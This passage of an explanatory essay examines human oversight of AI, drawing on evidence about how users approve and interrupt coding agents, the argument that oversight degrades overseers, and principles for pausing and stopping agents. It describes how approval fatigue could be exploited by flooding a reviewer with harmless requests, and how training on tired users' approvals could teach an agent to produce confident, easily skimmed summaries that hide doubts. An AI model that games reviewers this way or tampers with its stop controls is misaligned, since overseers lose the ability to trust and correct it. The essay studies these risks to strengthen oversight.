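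Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of decisions with the same tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. This shows that the workers were doing more than approving scores, though it does not prove that their individual decisions were more accurate.

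The hotline workers may have done better because they heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, whereas the physicians and ChatGPT worked from the same written case. Reviewers with their own source of information can check the software's answer against it, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such source.

### How people supervise coding agents

None of these studies involved agents that carry out long tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence on such agents from millions of interactions with the company's models. Much of that evidence concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch on automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

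| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. "New" means fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and about 10 in the second. Automatic approval passes 40% by about 750 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two changes as a shift in strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they can correct mistakes at the approval prompt and have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this interpretation is right, experienced users save their attention for the moments that need it, and may supervise better than someone who approves 50 actions without reading them.

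The same figures could also reflect worse supervision. Experienced users may set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 turns for new users, who interrupt five times, and in 30 of every 100 for experienced users, who interrupt nine times. Even if every interruption catches a mistake, the share of mistakes caught by interruption falls from 50% to 30%. The study did not measure how many mistakes the agent made, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

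Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. They gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to give context or a correction in about three of every 100 turns.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who disliked the agent's work had presumably stopped using it, and their absence may explain part of the rise in automatic approval.

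Nearly half of agents' tool calls on Anthropic's public platform were for software engineering. Programmers can test code, compare versions and undo a change before release, so watching from a distance is less risky for them than for a housing official, who cannot run a test to show whether a refusal was right. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

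About 0.8% of the tool calls on the platform appeared to be irreversible, or roughly 8,000 in a sample of almost a million. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on the most complex. A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

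Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells agents and gains if customers can use them with less labour. But its conclusion fits the wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to override and stop a system, not that they approve each step.

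Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence on who makes a good supervisor. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, users rated as experts in the subject still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a background in programming. But the comparison is partly circular, because a model rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user.

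### How using agents may weaken oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators practise less and lose track of what is going on. The remaining failures are rare and difficult, so people have to step in when they are least prepared.

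Training could reinforce the decline. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim and withholds approval from a long one that sets out the doubts. If developers train the next version on those approvals, the agent will learn to produce more of what tired people accept. The paper presents this as a risk that follows from how such training works and does not report an agent in which it has happened.

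Their remedies are the responsibility of both the developer and the organisation that uses the agent. The table shows how some of them apply to the housing benefit office.

| Problem | Remedy | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer sways the reviewer | She records her own view first | She decides whether a claimant qualifies before she can open the recommendation |
| Too many approvals wear her down | Automatic checks, grouped reviews and breaks | Software checks dates and sums; she reviews the whole claim once instead of approving 30 steps |
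| Nobody notices that her attention has slipped | Planted errors | Each month her files include some refusals that the office knows to be wrong |
| She loses her skills | Regular work without the agent | She decides claims unaided one day a fortnight |
| She gains by approving | Separate roles and no volume targets | Her manager does not judge her by the number of claims she closes |

Planted errors would supply the evidence that Green asks for, but evidence about any one official would build up slowly. If an official catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be between about 36% and 81%. Pooled results from 50 officials would give the office a much better idea of whether its review works. The office would also have to remove the planted errors before they reached a real claimant.

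These measures have drawbacks. An official who records her own view first does most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues admit that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate staff. An official who knows someone is timing her reviews may also leave files open longer without reading them. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

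The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. It accepts that better explanations and logs would help, but argues that users rarely study them closely and that an explanation can persuade someone to accept a wrong answer.

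The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the paper's slogan suggests. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation, self-reports, or tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often fits poorly with the idea that users simply grow more passive, but does not refute it. No one has tested the remedies together on people who supervise agents, and the paper calls for such studies. Unaided practice and breaks are simple enough to be worth adopting before those studies are done.

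### Matching oversight to risk and reversibility

If careful review takes a lot of resources, an organisation has to choose where to use it. Singapore convened researchers, companies and government bodies in May 2026 to discuss AI safety, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting *2026 Singapore Consensus*. In its companion report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

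Under the principle on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because they cannot approve every action in a long task. The options include prior approval, supervision, review in batches and review with the help of other AI systems. As an agent proves reliable, its deployer can relax the approval requirements.

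A related principle is that people must be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. One framework the report describes restricts an agent in stages, first slowing its tool calls, then cutting its access to sensitive resources, and shutting it down only in critical cases.

Reviewers who spend less attention on minor actions should be better able to assess major ones. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users who see constant prompts start approving them without looking. Attackers could exploit this habit by sending a reviewer many harmless requests before a harmful one.

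A decision can look reversible to the agency that made it even when the person it affects cannot recover what she lost. A housing agency can correct a wrongful refusal by paying the arrears two months later, but if the claimant has been evicted in the meantime, the payment does not give her back her home. The agency should therefore ask how long a claimant can wait for a correction, as well as whether it can change the record.

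Human oversight works well for actions that are fast only because nobody has built in a delay. For example, an agent about to send €50,000 to a new account could hold the transfer for an hour while a person checks it. The delay does little harm, and the person can stop the transfer before it becomes irreversible.

Human oversight is harder to apply when delay is also dangerous. Suppose an agent helps to run a regional power grid. A line fails, and the agent has two seconds to cut off a district of 10,000 homes. If it waits, the fault may spread and black out 200,000 homes. The operator can restore power within the hour, but a man in the district depends on a ventilator at home, and its backup battery is faulty.

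The stakes are high enough to justify requiring prior approval, but nobody can assess the situation in two seconds. Making the agent wait for permission would in practice mean risking the larger blackout. A stop button could only keep the agent from acting again.

People can still make the important choices in advance. If the operator counts only homes, cutting off the district is worthwhile when the chance of the larger blackout exceeds 5%, since 5% of 200,000 is 10,000. The operator and its regulator can set a higher threshold to reflect the danger to people who rely on medical equipment. They can also exempt lines that serve hospitals, keep a register of homes with ventilators, and limit how long a cut may last. Setting the threshold is a human decision at a defined point, so this approach is consistent with the Singapore principle. It would not satisfy a rule that a person must approve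 every irreversible action. Singapore's regulator recommends something close to that rule in guidance that the report cites.

Relaxing oversight as an agent proves reliable does not work well here. If such emergencies happen twice a year, the operator will need ten years to see 20 of them, and will learn little from thousands of quiet days about how the agent will behave when a line fails. The operator would have to test the agent on simulated faults, including combinations that have never occurred, before connecting it to the switches.

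The man with the ventilator has no part in this oversight. He did not choose the agent and cannot ask for a review before the power goes off. He depends on the register being up to date, on a working battery and, afterwards, on a right to compensation that does not require him to prove a fault in the software. Bengio and colleagues leave the subject of harm to people uninvolved in an agent's operation for further research.
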